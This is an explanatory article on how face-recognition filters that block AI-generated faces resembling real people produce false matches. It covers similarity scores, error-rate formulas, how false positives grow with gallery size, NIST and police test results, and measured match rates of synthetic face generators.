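# False matches in filters that block AI-generated faces resembling real people

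## How does a filter against resemblance to real people work?

Image and video generators can depict people who do not exist, but they can also make deepfakes, which are convincing pictures of real people doing things that never happened. Deepfakes become a worse problem as generators improve. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the model's added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing political or sexual imagery of real people. One possible safeguard is to check each finished picture before the user sees it and block it if a face in it too closely resembles that of a protected person.

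A filter of this kind uses face recognition, the technology that compares travellers with their passport photographs. The operator stores the faces of the people the filter protects in a gallery. Anyone whose face is in the gallery is an enrolled person, and the face being checked is the probe. The probe comes from an image generator rather than a camera, and it usually depicts no real person. If such a face happens to resemble an enrolled person closely enough, the filter stops a harmless picture, which is called a false block.

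### One portrait from request to release

Suppose a user asks for a photograph of a lighthouse keeper in her fifties, without naming anyone or uploading anything. The generator produces a portrait, and the filter then checks whether the face resembles a real person's.

A face detector, itself a neural network, draws a box around each face it finds and marks a few landmarks, typically five, on the eyes, nose and mouth. Detectors can mistake background for a face. In *Watchlist Challenge*, Kasım, Boult and colleagues (2024) lowered the settings of a standard detector until it found most of the faces in a set of surveillance photographs, but it then also detected faces in many patches of background. Such patches go on to the later steps like any other probe. If the detector misses every face in a picture, a matching filter has nothing to compare and lets the picture through.

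Next, the filter aligns the picture by rotating, shifting and scaling it so that the landmarks fall in standard positions, then crops it. This keeps a tilted head or a distant camera from counting as a difference between people. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for studying the faces of people with rare diseases, aligns both real and synthetic faces this way and crops them to 112 by 112 pixels.

A recognition network then converts the crop into a face embedding, a list of numbers that act as coordinates, with similar faces close together. One commonly used version of ArcFace, a well-known recognition network, produces 512 numbers. The network is trained to group photographs of the same person tightly and keep different people apart. The method also works on generated faces. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses ArcFace to measure whether a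 generator keeps producing the same face from different random starting points.

The network does not need to have seen the enrolled people during training. Günther, Cruz and colleagues note in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* that the people in the training data generally differ from those in the gallery. An operator can therefore enrol someone new by running their photographs through the same steps and storing the result. The baseline system of Kasım and colleagues averages ten embeddings into one per person, while an entry from the company DERMALOG kept all ten and used only the best score. Keeping all ten helps when the enrolled person appears in an unusual pose, but it also gives a stranger ten chances to match instead of one.

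The filter now compares the lighthouse keeper with the whole gallery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition software. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, most search algorithms compute a separate score for each of the N entries in the gallery, then sort the scores. A significant minority work differently, which affects how their errors grow.

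In the last step, the filter blocks the portrait if the highest score reaches the match threshold and otherwise releases it to the user. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on the NIST tests, describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy. He also separates "lights out" systems, which act on the score alone, from investigations, in which a human looks through the candidates. Meta, in *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*, describes comparing faces in suspected scam advertisements with embeddings of public figures, where a match only starts a further check on whether somebody is misusing the image. A generator that returns pictures within seconds leaves little time for human review, so a filter attached to one will tend to run lights out.

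### The similarity score

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings *a* and *b*,

$$s(a,b)=\cos\theta=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the embeddings' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two in opposite directions score −1. Some papers instead use the cosine distance, 1 − *s*, where a small value means a close resemblance.

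Take embeddings of three numbers instead of 512. The probe is (2, 1, 2), and the gallery holds two people, Anna at (1, 2, 2) and Bea at (2, −2, 1). Each of the three lists has length 3, since for the probe √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 and the others work out the same. The scores are then

- Anna: (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (3×3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89
- Bea: (2×2 − 1×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 4/9 ≈ 0.44

The filter reports a match with Anna and blocks the picture if the threshold is 0.6, but releases it if the threshold is 0.9.

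A similarity score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that the same algorithm gives to pairs of different people. A score of 0.89 does not mean an 89% chance that the portrait shows Anna, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explicitly rules out that reading. Each developer chooses its own scale, and a threshold often does not carry over even from one version of an algorithm to the next. Grother gives an example with photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored them at 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score so high on that algorithm. A 2014 algorithm from another company scored them at 0.562 but failed to match them.

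### The error rates

Testers run an algorithm on pairs of faces whose identities they know. A mated pair shows the same person twice, and a non-mated pair shows two different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs whose similarity score reaches the threshold.

A filter makes more than one comparison per search, however, and its users see the result of the whole search. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return at least one match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return them with a score at or above the threshold. The table follows NIST's definitions.

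| | Single comparison (1:1) | Search (1:N) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do these two faces belong to the same person? | Does this face belong to anyone in the gallery? |
| Scores computed | One | Usually one for each of the N entries |
| To get a stranger right | One score must stay below the threshold | All N scores must stay below it |
| Rate of wrong matches | FMR, out of all non-mated pairs | FPIR, out of all searches for people outside the gallery |
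| Rate of misses | False non-match rate (FNMR), out of all mated pairs | FNIR, out of all searches for enrolled people |

The two rates of wrong matches can differ greatly on the same data. If a filter compares 100 generated portraits, none of them depicting an enrolled person, with a gallery of 1,000 people, it makes 100,000 comparisons. If five of those comparisons reach the threshold, each for a different portrait, the FMR is 5 in 100,000, or 0.005%. The FPIR is 5 in 100, so the filter wrongly blocks one portrait in twenty. The difference depends on the size of the gallery, so an operator can learn little from a vendor's FMR without knowing how many people the gallery will hold.

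FPIR and FNIR pull against each other. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches and more misses, and a lower one does the reverse.

The base rate is the share of generated faces, before filtering, that depict an enrolled person. It depends on the users and the generator, not on the matcher. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and a filter has an FPIR of 1% and an FNIR of 10%. Out of 10,000 generated faces, 10 depict an enrolled person, and the filter blocks 9 of them. It also blocks about 100 of the other 9,990. More than nine in ten of its blocks are therefore false, even though it blocks only about 1% of harmless faces.

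### Searching for people who are not there

Much early research on face identification studied closed-set identification, which assumes that every probe belongs to somebody in the gallery, so the software only has to pick the right entry. A filter on a generator faces open-set identification, in which the probe often belongs to nobody in the gallery. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, make a related distinction between positive identification, where the operator expects to find the person (an employee entering an office), and negative identification, where the operator presumes that the person is absent (a casino watching for compulsive gamblers). A resemblance filter performs negative identification, because its operator presumes that a generated face matches nobody in the gallery.

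It is still an extreme case. In the test set of Kasım and colleagues, a little under half of the labelled faces belonged to nobody on the watchlist. Unless users are mostly trying to make deepfakes, nearly every face in the portraits, advertisements and crowd scenes they request from a generator belongs to nobody in the gallery, so the filter should almost always find no match.

Günther and colleagues built a gallery of 602 people from a standard set of photographs and searched it with images that included 4,096 people the system had never seen. Applying a single threshold to cosine similarity scores worked well when everyone searched for was in the gallery, but poorly when strangers were included. A method that fits a separate probability curve to each gallery face, based on how closely the most similar other people resemble it, worked better with strangers. The experiment used an older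 recognition network, so its figures are a poor guide to current software. But the underlying problem remains, because a single threshold treats an enrolled person with many near-lookalikes the same as one with an unusual face.

### Safeguards that do not match faces

Several other safeguards keep real people out of generated pictures, and a refusal looks much the same to the user whichever safeguard caused it.

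The simplest filter checks the prompt and refuses requests that contain certain names. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) includes textual blocklists among Sora's safeguards. A name filter needs no gallery of faces, and a plain blocklist needs no threshold because a name is either on it or not. Because the filter acts before a face is generated, it cannot react to chance resemblance, but it also misses prompts that describe a politician without naming him.

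An operator can also refuse faces altogether. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes a setting that disables people and faces in generated images, and an operator could limit such a rule to realistic faces. The rule needs no gallery or match threshold because it doesn't depend on whom a face resembles. If a detector enforces it, the detector will have a confidence threshold for whether a face is present. The rule would block the lighthouse keeper every time, whomever she resembled.

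The third alternative is to show the finished picture to a multimodal model, which takes in both images and text, and ask whether it depicts a known person. OpenAI uses a model of this general type to check each output of ChatGPT Images 2.5 against its content policies, and describes no face gallery or match threshold for it. Such a model's information about faces is spread through its weights. An operator can count its wrong refusals on a set of test pictures, and can perhaps set a cutoff on its confidence, but cannot list the people it protects or predict the effect of adding another thousand.

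Only the matching filter has both a gallery and a match threshold, so the effect of gallery size on false matches applies only to it. Public documentation does not always show which kind of filter is in use. Google Cloud, for example, has separate codes for celebrities detected in the prompt and in the output image, but does not explain how the software recognizes a celebrity in the image.

### When the probe has no true identity

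In ordinary face recognition, a false match occurs when the software links photographs of two different people, and records such as birth certificates could prove the error. A generated face has no identity to check in this way. If the generated lighthouse keeper scores 0.89 against Anna, there is no second woman whose face was wrongly matched to Anna's.

The most useful definition of a false match depends on how the likeness got into the picture. Here it means a match to an enrolled person whose likeness arose by chance, not from the request or from copying by the model. If the user typed Anna's name or uploaded her photograph, the match is correct. It is also correct if the generator reproduced Anna from its training pictures without anyone asking, which is called identity leakage. *This Face Does Not Exist... but It Might Be Yours!* reports experiments with the face generator StyleGAN2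 in which identity leaked from training photographs into synthetic faces according to some methods but not all. The base rate follows the same definition, so a generated face counts as really depicting Anna only if the request or copying put her there. Other standards are possible, such as whether an ordinary viewer would recognize her.

The definition can be hard to apply. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a user describes uploading a picture of a friend seen from behind and asking the generator to turn her around. The invented face looked like the actress, and for a while the tool refused to work on the image any further. The user hadn't asked for Lawrence, but she is photographed so often that the generator may well have copied her. In that case, a match would have been correct, however unfair the refusal felt to the user.

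## How do false matches grow as more people are protected?

Suppose the lighthouse keeper's face isn't based on Anna or anyone else in the gallery, so any match would be a coincidence. The filter still compares it with every enrolled person, and each comparison adds to the risk of a false match. For most search algorithms, but not all, a short formula converts the risk from one comparison into the risk from a whole search.

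### From one comparison to a whole gallery

For a face that belongs to nobody in the gallery, each comparison stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. The filter releases the portrait only if all N comparisons stay below. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, these probabilities multiply to (1 − FMR)^N. In every other case the filter blocks the portrait, so

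$$\text{FPIR}=1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

NIST calls this the binomial model. When the FMR is far below 1/N, it simplifies to

$$\text{FPIR}\approx N\times\text{FMR}$$

The product N × FMR is the average number of false matches in one search. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, calls this average the selectivity. When false matches are rare, few searches produce more than one, so the average and the FPIR are nearly equal. In a larger gallery, some faces match two or three people. The average includes all of those matches, but the filter can block a picture only once, so the FPIR is lower than the average.

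The middle columns of this table assume an FMR of one in a million.

| People in the gallery | Average false matches per search | FPIR | FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 1 billion |

One in a million is a strict FMR by everyday standards. Grother gives it as roughly what Apple claims for Face ID, which unlocks a phone by comparing a face only with the phone owner's. A filter compares each face with everyone it protects, so at the same FMR it would block one harmless face in a thousand if it protected 1,000 people, and almost two in three if it protected a million.

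The last column comes from solving the formula for the FMR, which gives approximately FPIR/N. For a million people and an example target FPIR of 0.1%, the FMR has to be about one in a billion. Even checking that an algorithm reaches this rate is hard. Photographs of 100,000 different people make about five billion pairs, of which only about five should falsely match at that rate. Five cases of the same person listed under two names would double the count.

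### The closest stranger

A larger gallery does not change how closely two particular faces resemble each other. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (Friedman, Djanian and colleagues, 2020) tested this with simulated data for up to 100,000 people and police photographs of about 13,000. The balance between false matches and misses in single comparisons did not change systematically with the number of people.

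The share of searches that ranked the right person first did fall as the gallery grew, by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling. In one simulation it fell from about 58% with 1,000 people to below 15% with 64,000. The simulated faces had only ten features each, far less information than a modern embedding holds, so these percentages do not predict how a current system would perform.

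The two results are consistent. When a probe shows Anna, her score depends only on the probe and her stored photograph, so adding other people doesn't change it. The highest score among everyone else never falls as people are added, and it rises whenever a new person resembles the probe more closely than the others do.

That highest score usually rises slowly. Suppose the scores of non-mated pairs follow a bell curve. One score in a thousand then lies more than 3.1 standard deviations above the average, one in a million more than 4.8, and one in a billion more than 6.0. To hold the FPIR at 0.1%, the threshold must be 4.8 standard deviations above the average for a gallery of 1,000 people and 6.0 for a million. Protecting a thousand times as many people thus increases the threshold's distance from the average by only about a quarter. However, the filter then misses enrolled people whose scores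 fall between the old threshold and the new one.

Real scores follow this curve only roughly. In a NIST search of 12 million mugshots, some non-mated scores were as high as mated ones. Grother attributes this to twins and siblings, and to people who appeared in the database under two identities.

In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) measured the rise using ArcFace and police photographs of adult African-American men. For each of eight people, they searched galleries of three sizes for the most similar stranger. The average cosine similarity between a person and their closest stranger was 0.181 with 500 images, 0.249 with 5,000 and 0.406 with about 24,000. Earlier research that they cite found the same shift in non-mated scores (between different people), while mated scores (between images of the same person)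 stayed largely unchanged.

The score rose with gallery size, as the theory predicts, but the last increase is suspiciously large. The score rose more than twice as much between 5,000 and 24,000 images as between 500 and 5,000, although the gallery grew by a smaller factor. The largest gallery came from a later release of the photograph collection, so something other than size may have contributed. With only eight people, the last increase was also not statistically significant.

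The same experiment tested whether these strangers look alike to people as well as to software. Participants learned a face and then looked for it among six photographs that did not include that person. They picked the closest stranger in about 8% of trials when that stranger came from the 500-image gallery, 9% with the 5,000-image gallery and 20% with the largest. So a human reviewer checking a filter's matches could face harder decisions as the gallery grows.

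One search from 2015 shows the same effect in a single case. In *Face Search at Scale*, Wang, Otto and Jain (2015) looked for a photograph of one of the Boston Marathon bombers. Their system ranked it first in a gallery of 5 million faces but eighth in one of 80 million, behind seven wrong images. Face recognition has improved so much since then that these ranks are only of historical interest.

### Misses in galleries of millions

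The largest public measurements come from NIST's one-to-many test, now called FRTE 1:N, whose mugshot trials use galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million people. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, the test compares the algorithms' FNIRs at a fixed FPIR of 0.003, or three false positives in a thousand searches. An algorithm that follows the binomial formula would need an FMR of about one in 530 million to reach that FPIR in the smaller gallery and one in four billion in the larger.

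The best algorithms still find nearly everyone. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* (2023) gave Idemia's success rate in the 12-million category as 99.88%, a miss rate of 0.12%. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) put NEC's miss rate (FNIR) at 0.15%. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first at 12 million in the latest round and that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

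Those results come from different years and companies, so they cannot show how much worse one algorithm does with a larger gallery. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) compares gallery sizes directly, though with algorithms from 2018 and without a threshold. It reports how often the right person was missing from an algorithm's 50 best candidates. When the gallery grew from 640,000 people to 12 million, this rate rose from 0.08% to 0.09% for NEC's algorithm and from 0.04% to 0.06% for Microsoft's.

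An automatic filter needs a score threshold, because a search without one returns candidates for every generated face. But the threshold also excludes some people whom the algorithm ranked correctly. Grother and colleagues found that for at least 5% of images, the algorithm often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to tell a true match from a false one. A filter that runs without human review must either miss these people or accept more false blocks.

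### Algorithms whose false positive rate stays flat

Some algorithms are an exception to the formula, according to NIST, because they adjust the upper end of the non-mated scores so that the FPIR at a given threshold stays the same as the gallery grows. If such an algorithm wrongly matches 0.1% of strangers searched against a gallery of 1,000, it also wrongly matches about 0.1% of those searched against a gallery of a million.

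NIST knows this only from test results, because companies submit their algorithms as sealed software and the testers see only the output scores. The testers can search galleries of different sizes for the same strangers, keep the threshold fixed and see whether the FPIR rises. NIST cites a SenseTime algorithm as an example of the expected straight-line growth and an NEC algorithm as an example of the exception.

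These companies keep their methods for adjusting scores secret, but a simple method would have this effect. Suppose the closest stranger typically scores 0.25 in a small gallery and 0.40 in a large one. If the algorithm subtracts that gallery's typical value from every top score, the closest stranger ends up near zero in either gallery, and a single threshold works for both.

However, the algorithm cannot determine whether a probe shows a stranger or Anna, so it has to subtract the same amount from Anna's score. With the larger gallery, a blurred or unusual picture of her might then fall below the threshold. In this simple version, the adjustment amounts to raising the threshold automatically, so a larger gallery leads to more misses instead of more false matches. A cleverer method might cause fewer misses. NIST gives no figure for the increase in misses, but an operator could measure it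 by comparing the FNIR in a small gallery and a large one at the same threshold.

A different method also kept false positives from growing. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) ran each probe through ten separately trained recognition networks and accepted a match only if all ten ranked the same person first, with no similarity threshold. With good photographs, this rule wrongly accepted 8.3% of strangers with a gallery of 2,500 people and 6.1% with one of 12,500, because the networks were less likely to all pick the same person for a stranger when there were more people to choose from. Misses did rise in the experiment, but the rule missed practically none of the enrolled people at either size.

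When the researchers reduced the probes to 18 by 18 pixels, the larger gallery raised misses from 8.6% to 15.7%. Even for good photographs, a false positive rate of 6% would be a serious problem for a filter if most of the faces it checks are harmless.

### A police test of watchlists

Police forces use open-set identification on the street, where most passers-by are on no list. Mansfield's study for the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested NEC software that two British forces used to compare live video with a watchlist (the police term for a gallery). In July and August 2022, about 400 recruited people walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them several times. The testers then compared the recorded video with a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs. They separately checked how often the software recognized the recruits when their own photographs were on the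 watchlist.

The police software has its own score scale, with a default threshold of 0.60. This table gives results at the default face-detection settings, except for one replacement camera, whose settings the testers adjusted.

| Threshold | Enrolled people missed | FPIR with 178,000 images, measured | FPIR with 10,000 images, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 6% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 12% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
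| 0.60 | 15% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 18% | 0.05% | below 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 21% | 0% | below 0.004% |

In the first two columns of results, raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 removed every observed false match but more than tripled the misses. A strict threshold causes unusually many misses in street video because crowds hide faces from the camera. When the testers searched with still photographs of the same people, only 13 of about 4,000 searches gave the right person a score below 0.653, the highest score between any two different people apart from identical twins. A threshold just above that would have missed about 0.3%. But the testers had taken all the photographs within a day or two, and older ones would probably have scored lower. A filter on a portrait generator has better pictures than a street camera, so its miss rate may be closer to the one for still photographs.

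Mansfield calculated the figures in the last column by dividing the results for 178,000 images by 17.8, without running the software on a 10,000-image watchlist. This assumes that false matches grow in proportion to the size of the watchlist, which such a test might have checked. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which uses the same video and photographs to test another company's software, scales its results in the same way.

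The division is especially doubtful for the NEC software because NIST's example of an algorithm with a flat FPIR also came from NEC. The police version may work differently. If it doesn't, its FPIR with 10,000 images at the default threshold would be close to the measured 0.25%, about 18 times the calculated figure.

The measured rates are also uncertain. Each came from about 4,000 passes. Even if 4,000 independent passes produced no false matches, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.075%. The uncertainty here is larger because the same people passed several times, so the passes were not independent.

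The study still helps show how strict a filter would have to be. An FPIR of 0.25% with 178,000 images corresponds to an FMR of about one in 70 million. If growth is linear, the same threshold would wrongly match about 1.4% of strangers to someone in a gallery of a million images. A generator that used this software to protect a million people could therefore block more than one harmless face in a hundred, even if the software rarely wrongly flags passers-by when used with a police watchlist.

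### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the comparisons in a search are independent, but some faces match strangers far more often than others. In Mansfield's searches with still photographs, ten scores between different people exceeded 0.60, and they came from photographs of only four people. One of those four matched five strangers, and Mansfield could not find the reason. In NPL's 2026 test, three people accounted for all the false alerts at the threshold it used for its main results.

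This clustering usually lowers the overall FPIR but raises it sharply for a few faces. With a gallery of 100,000 people and an average FMR of one in a million, the FPIR is 9.5% if all faces are equally likely to match. If instead one face in a hundred has an FMR of one in 10,000 and the other 99 never match anyone, the average FMR is the same. The filter then blocks nearly every face in the high-risk group and none of the rest, for an overall FPIR of about 1%. For a user illustrating a comic, the filter might never block a picture, or it might block a main character in almost every one.

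The FPIR cannot exceed N × FMR, however the matches cluster, provided the FMR is right for the probes and gallery in question. This limit holds even where the full formula is wrong. The FMR also varies between demographic groups, and NIST has a version of the formula that accounts for the make-up of the gallery.

When a filter stores several photographs of each person, N could mean the number of people or the number of photographs. NIST's gallery of 12 million people holds 26.1 million images when it includes every available photograph. The 180,000 images in NPL's 2026 test show about 116,000 people. Each extra photograph of the same person adds a chance of a false match, but a smaller one than a photograph of a new person would, because a face that resembles one photograph of someone will often resemble the others too.

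With 10,000 people, ten photographs of each and an FMR of one in a million, the FPIR should be between 1%, if a person's ten photographs always give the same result, and 9.5%, if they give independent results. An operator who averages each person's ten embeddings into one makes only 10,000 comparisons, but has to measure the FMR again with averaged embeddings.

The extra photographs may not reduce misses much either. In the 2019 NIST results, NEC's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.31% of searches with one recent photograph per person and 0.14% with all of each person's photographs. After the testers excluded labelling errors and unsuitable images, the rates were 0.13% and 0.12%. NIST (2021) removed more unsuitable images, such as side views and faces on T-shirts, and found that galleries with only recent photographs gave better accuracy.

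The formula also fails when an operator measures the FMR on one kind of picture and uses it for another. Grother shows that tiny images can produce high scores between different people, giving an example where one image is only 32 by 24 pixels. The FMR also rises as heads turn away from the camera. Small faces in the background of a generated crowd scene could cause both problems, even if the filter works well on large portraits.

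Poor images can also cause missed matches instead of false ones. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold on good photographs and then used it on badly degraded probes. The system found fewer than 2% of the enrolled people but correctly rejected nearly all strangers. Yet earlier research they cite found FPIRs above 20% with poor images. The type of error seems to depend on the algorithm, the kind of damage and whether the gallery photographs are poor too.

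Generated portraits can differ from the calibration photographs even when they are sharp and face the camera. NIST and NPL measured their rates on photographs and video of real people, mostly in police custody or on the street. If a generator tends to produce faces that resemble one another or the celebrities in a gallery, the FMR for those faces at the same threshold could be much higher. Under the formula, that error would multiply across the gallery, so an operator needs to measure the FMR on faces from the generator.

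## How often does a generated face match a real person?

The most useful measurement comes from *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on giving robots and AI agents faces that recognition software would not confuse with an enrolled person's. For comparison, the researchers also searched a gallery of 360,232 real people for matches to faces from three existing generators. Between 6% and 47% of the generated faces matched somebody, depending on the generator.

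### A search through 360,232 people

The gallery held everyone in Glint360K, a large collection of photographs for training face recognition. The matcher was an ArcFace network trained on the same collection, so it had learned to tell these people apart. Ji and colleagues summed the embeddings of each person's photographs and rescaled the sum to length 1, which gave one averaged entry per person. They then computed an embedding for each synthetic face and counted a match if its cosine similarity with any entry was at least 0.391.

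All three generators are research systems that make training data for face recognition. They can produce many pictures of each invented person, so the results count invented people (synthetic identities) instead of pictures.

| Generator | Synthetic identities | Share matching at least one real person | Implied FMR, per 10 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCFace | 10,000 | 28% | 9 |
| Arc2Face | 10,000 | 6% | 2 |
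| Vec2Face | 10,000 | 46% | 17 |
| Vec2Face | 100,000 | 47% | 18 |
| Vec2Face | 500,000 | 47% | 18 |
| Vec2Face, with inputs chosen to avoid the gallery | 500,000 | 1.6% | 0.4 |

Ji and colleagues report the share of identities that match nobody, so the third column is 100% minus their figure. The last column is the FMR, calculated from the binomial formula, that would produce each share if all comparisons were independent and equally likely to give a false match.

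For Vec2Face, the share of generated faces that matched a real person hardly changed as the number of identities rose from 10,000 to 500,000. This makes sense because each face is compared with the same gallery, however many other faces the generator produces.

### What each generator started from

*DCFace* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a generator whose user hasn't named anyone. It combines two diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing random noise. One model, trained on the FFHQ portrait collection, generates a face without any description of whose it should be. The other redraws that face with the pose, lighting and image quality of a photograph from CASIA-WebFace, a collection showing about 10,500 real people.

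Kim and colleagues had applied a resemblance filter before publishing their dataset. They generated 200,000 faces and discarded those with sunglasses and those that scored above 0.3 against anyone in CASIA-WebFace, which left 105,446. If Ji and colleagues used identities from the published dataset, the 28% is the match rate after that filter. The filter may have lowered the rate only slightly, since it covered few people compared with the new gallery, or it may have lowered it more by removing many ordinary-looking faces that would have matched other people too.

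Vec2Face generates a face to fit a given embedding. In *Vec2Face*, Wu, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how the embeddings of real faces vary, then sampled random embeddings with the same average and spread. These embeddings need not belong to anyone, but they fall in the region where real people's embeddings lie. Wu and colleagues trained the generator on embeddings from an ArcFace network that had been trained on Glint360K, the collection in Ji and colleagues' gallery. This may have contributed to the high match rate, though neither paper tests that.

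The last row of the table shows how much the match rate depends on the input. The same generator matched a real person 47% of the time with its usual inputs and 1.6% of the time with embeddings that Ji and colleagues had chosen to keep away from those in the gallery. A commercial generator takes prompts instead of embeddings, and its match rate could also depend heavily on what people ask for. With a gallery of celebrities, requests for glamorous film stars might produce many more matches than requests for people in other jobs.

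The result for Arc2Face is harder to interpret. This generator also draws faces to fit embeddings, but Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024), in *Arc2Face*, built it around an ArcFace network trained on a different collection, WebFace42M. Ji and colleagues tested whether the embedding of each finished face scored above 0.6 against the requested embedding. None of the Arc2Face pictures passed, although Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues had measured an average similarity of 0.74 between the requested and finished faces.

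A mix-up between the two networks would explain the difference, because embeddings from different networks are not interchangeable, even if the networks have the same design. Ji and colleagues do not specify which network supplied the inputs. If it was the wrong one, Arc2Face received unusable embeddings, and the 6% is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. If only the later check used the wrong network, the 6% could still be right.

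### How often would real strangers match?

Real people who are not in the gallery would sometimes match a face in it too, so their match rate is the natural baseline for judging whether a generator's 28% is high.

Ji and colleagues report that 99.7% of real faces from CASIA-WebFace matched someone in the Glint360K gallery. Both collections consist largely of web photographs of public figures, so most of the people in CASIA-WebFace are probably in the gallery too, and matching them is correct. The 99.7% therefore mainly measures how far the two collections overlap. Mistaking it for the rate of chance matches would make generated faces look far safer than real ones.

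A better baseline can be calculated from an appendix to the same paper. Ji and colleagues took sets of real people from Glint360K and measured how many matched nobody else in their set, using the same matcher and threshold. This share stayed above 99% for sets of up to 12,777 people and above 90% for sets of up to 141,248. If *S* is the share who match nobody in a set of *n* people, each person has faced *n* − 1 comparisons, so

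$$S\approx(1-p)^{\,n-1},\qquad p\approx 1-S^{1/(n-1)}$$

where *p* is the FMR for these people. The two results give

- 12,777 people: *p* ≈ 7.9 in 10 million
- 141,248 people: *p* ≈ 7.5 in 10 million

The estimates agree closely, although one set is eleven times the size of the other. They imply that 24% to 25% of real strangers would match somebody in a gallery of 360,232 people. This figure is calculated, because Ji and colleagues did not run that search.

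By this baseline, DCFace faces match real people only slightly more often than other real people do. Vec2Face faces match at about twice the baseline rate, and Arc2Face faces at about a quarter of it, if the Arc2Face result is valid. With 10,000 identities, random sampling would move the DCFace figure by less than one percentage point in most repeats, but the baseline is much less certain.

The matcher learned to distinguish the same people used to calculate the match rate, so new people would probably match more often. Ji and colleagues also do not state whether this test represented each real person by one photograph or by an average of several. That choice could change the rate in either direction.

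Duplicate entries could push the estimate up instead. Wu and colleagues note that collections of real faces contain some twins, close relatives and actors listed twice under the names of different characters. Such effects might be large in CASIA-WebFace, where 10% of the roughly 10,600 people matched someone else in the collection. That implies an FMR of about 1 in 100,000, about 13 times the Glint360K estimate. At that rate, 97% of strangers would match someone in the large gallery. Duplicates probably make this prediction far too high, because a person listed twice in one collection does not gain more duplicates as a gallery of other people grows.

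*FaceKit* is a good example of how to measure the baseline directly, though its generator was a specialized one trained on photographs of patients with rare diseases. The study compared 4,746 synthetic faces and 957 real photographs held out of training with the training photographs. At every threshold tested, the synthetic faces were no more likely than the held-out photographs to match a training patient. The held-out photographs showed the same syndromes, so the baseline included the resemblance between children who share a condition.

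Ji and colleagues could have run a similar test with data from another of their experiments. That experiment used 180,000 people from a different collection, none of whom were in the original gallery. Searching the gallery for them would have shown directly how often a real person's face matches a stranger's.

### Why the benchmark error rate predicts too many matches

Ji and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.391 using IJB-B, a public benchmark of photographs and video frames. About 2 in 100,000 of the benchmark's pairs from different people scored at or above that threshold. At that rate, an operator making 360,232 comparisons per search would have expected an average of 7.2 false matches per search, with 99.9% of generated faces matching at least one person and being blocked.

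The calculation from real people in Glint360K gives an FMR about 25 times lower. Several differences between the benchmark and the gallery could explain the gap.

The false match rate (FMR) measured on IJB-B may partly reflect image quality, since the benchmark includes difficult pictures. The estimate also rests on few errors. IJB-B has about eight million non-mated pairs (images of two different people), so an FMR of 2 in 100,000 corresponds to about 160 false matches. A few poor images or mislabelled people could account for many of those.

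Another factor is that the matcher was trained to distinguish the people in the gallery from one another, but was not trained on most of the people in an outside benchmark.

Averaging the gallery photographs also matters. Suppose a stranger scores 0.10, 0.15 and 0.42 against three photographs of Anna, with the high score arising because both pictures are dark and blurred. If the filter stores the photographs separately, the third one causes a false match. If it stores their average, and Anna's photographs score 0.46 against each other, the stranger's score is

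$$\frac{(0.10+0.15+0.42)/3}{0.80}\approx 0.28$$

The 0.80 is the length of the averaged embedding before rescaling. The accidental match disappears because only one photograph supported it, but averaging can strengthen a resemblance that all the photographs share. A stranger who scored 0.35 against all three would score 0.44 against the average and become a false match. IJB-B also groups several images of a person in many of its comparisons, so averaging probably explains only part of the gap.

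Finally, false matches may cluster on a few faces, as they did in the police tests. If so, the share of faces that match anyone could be far below 99.9%.

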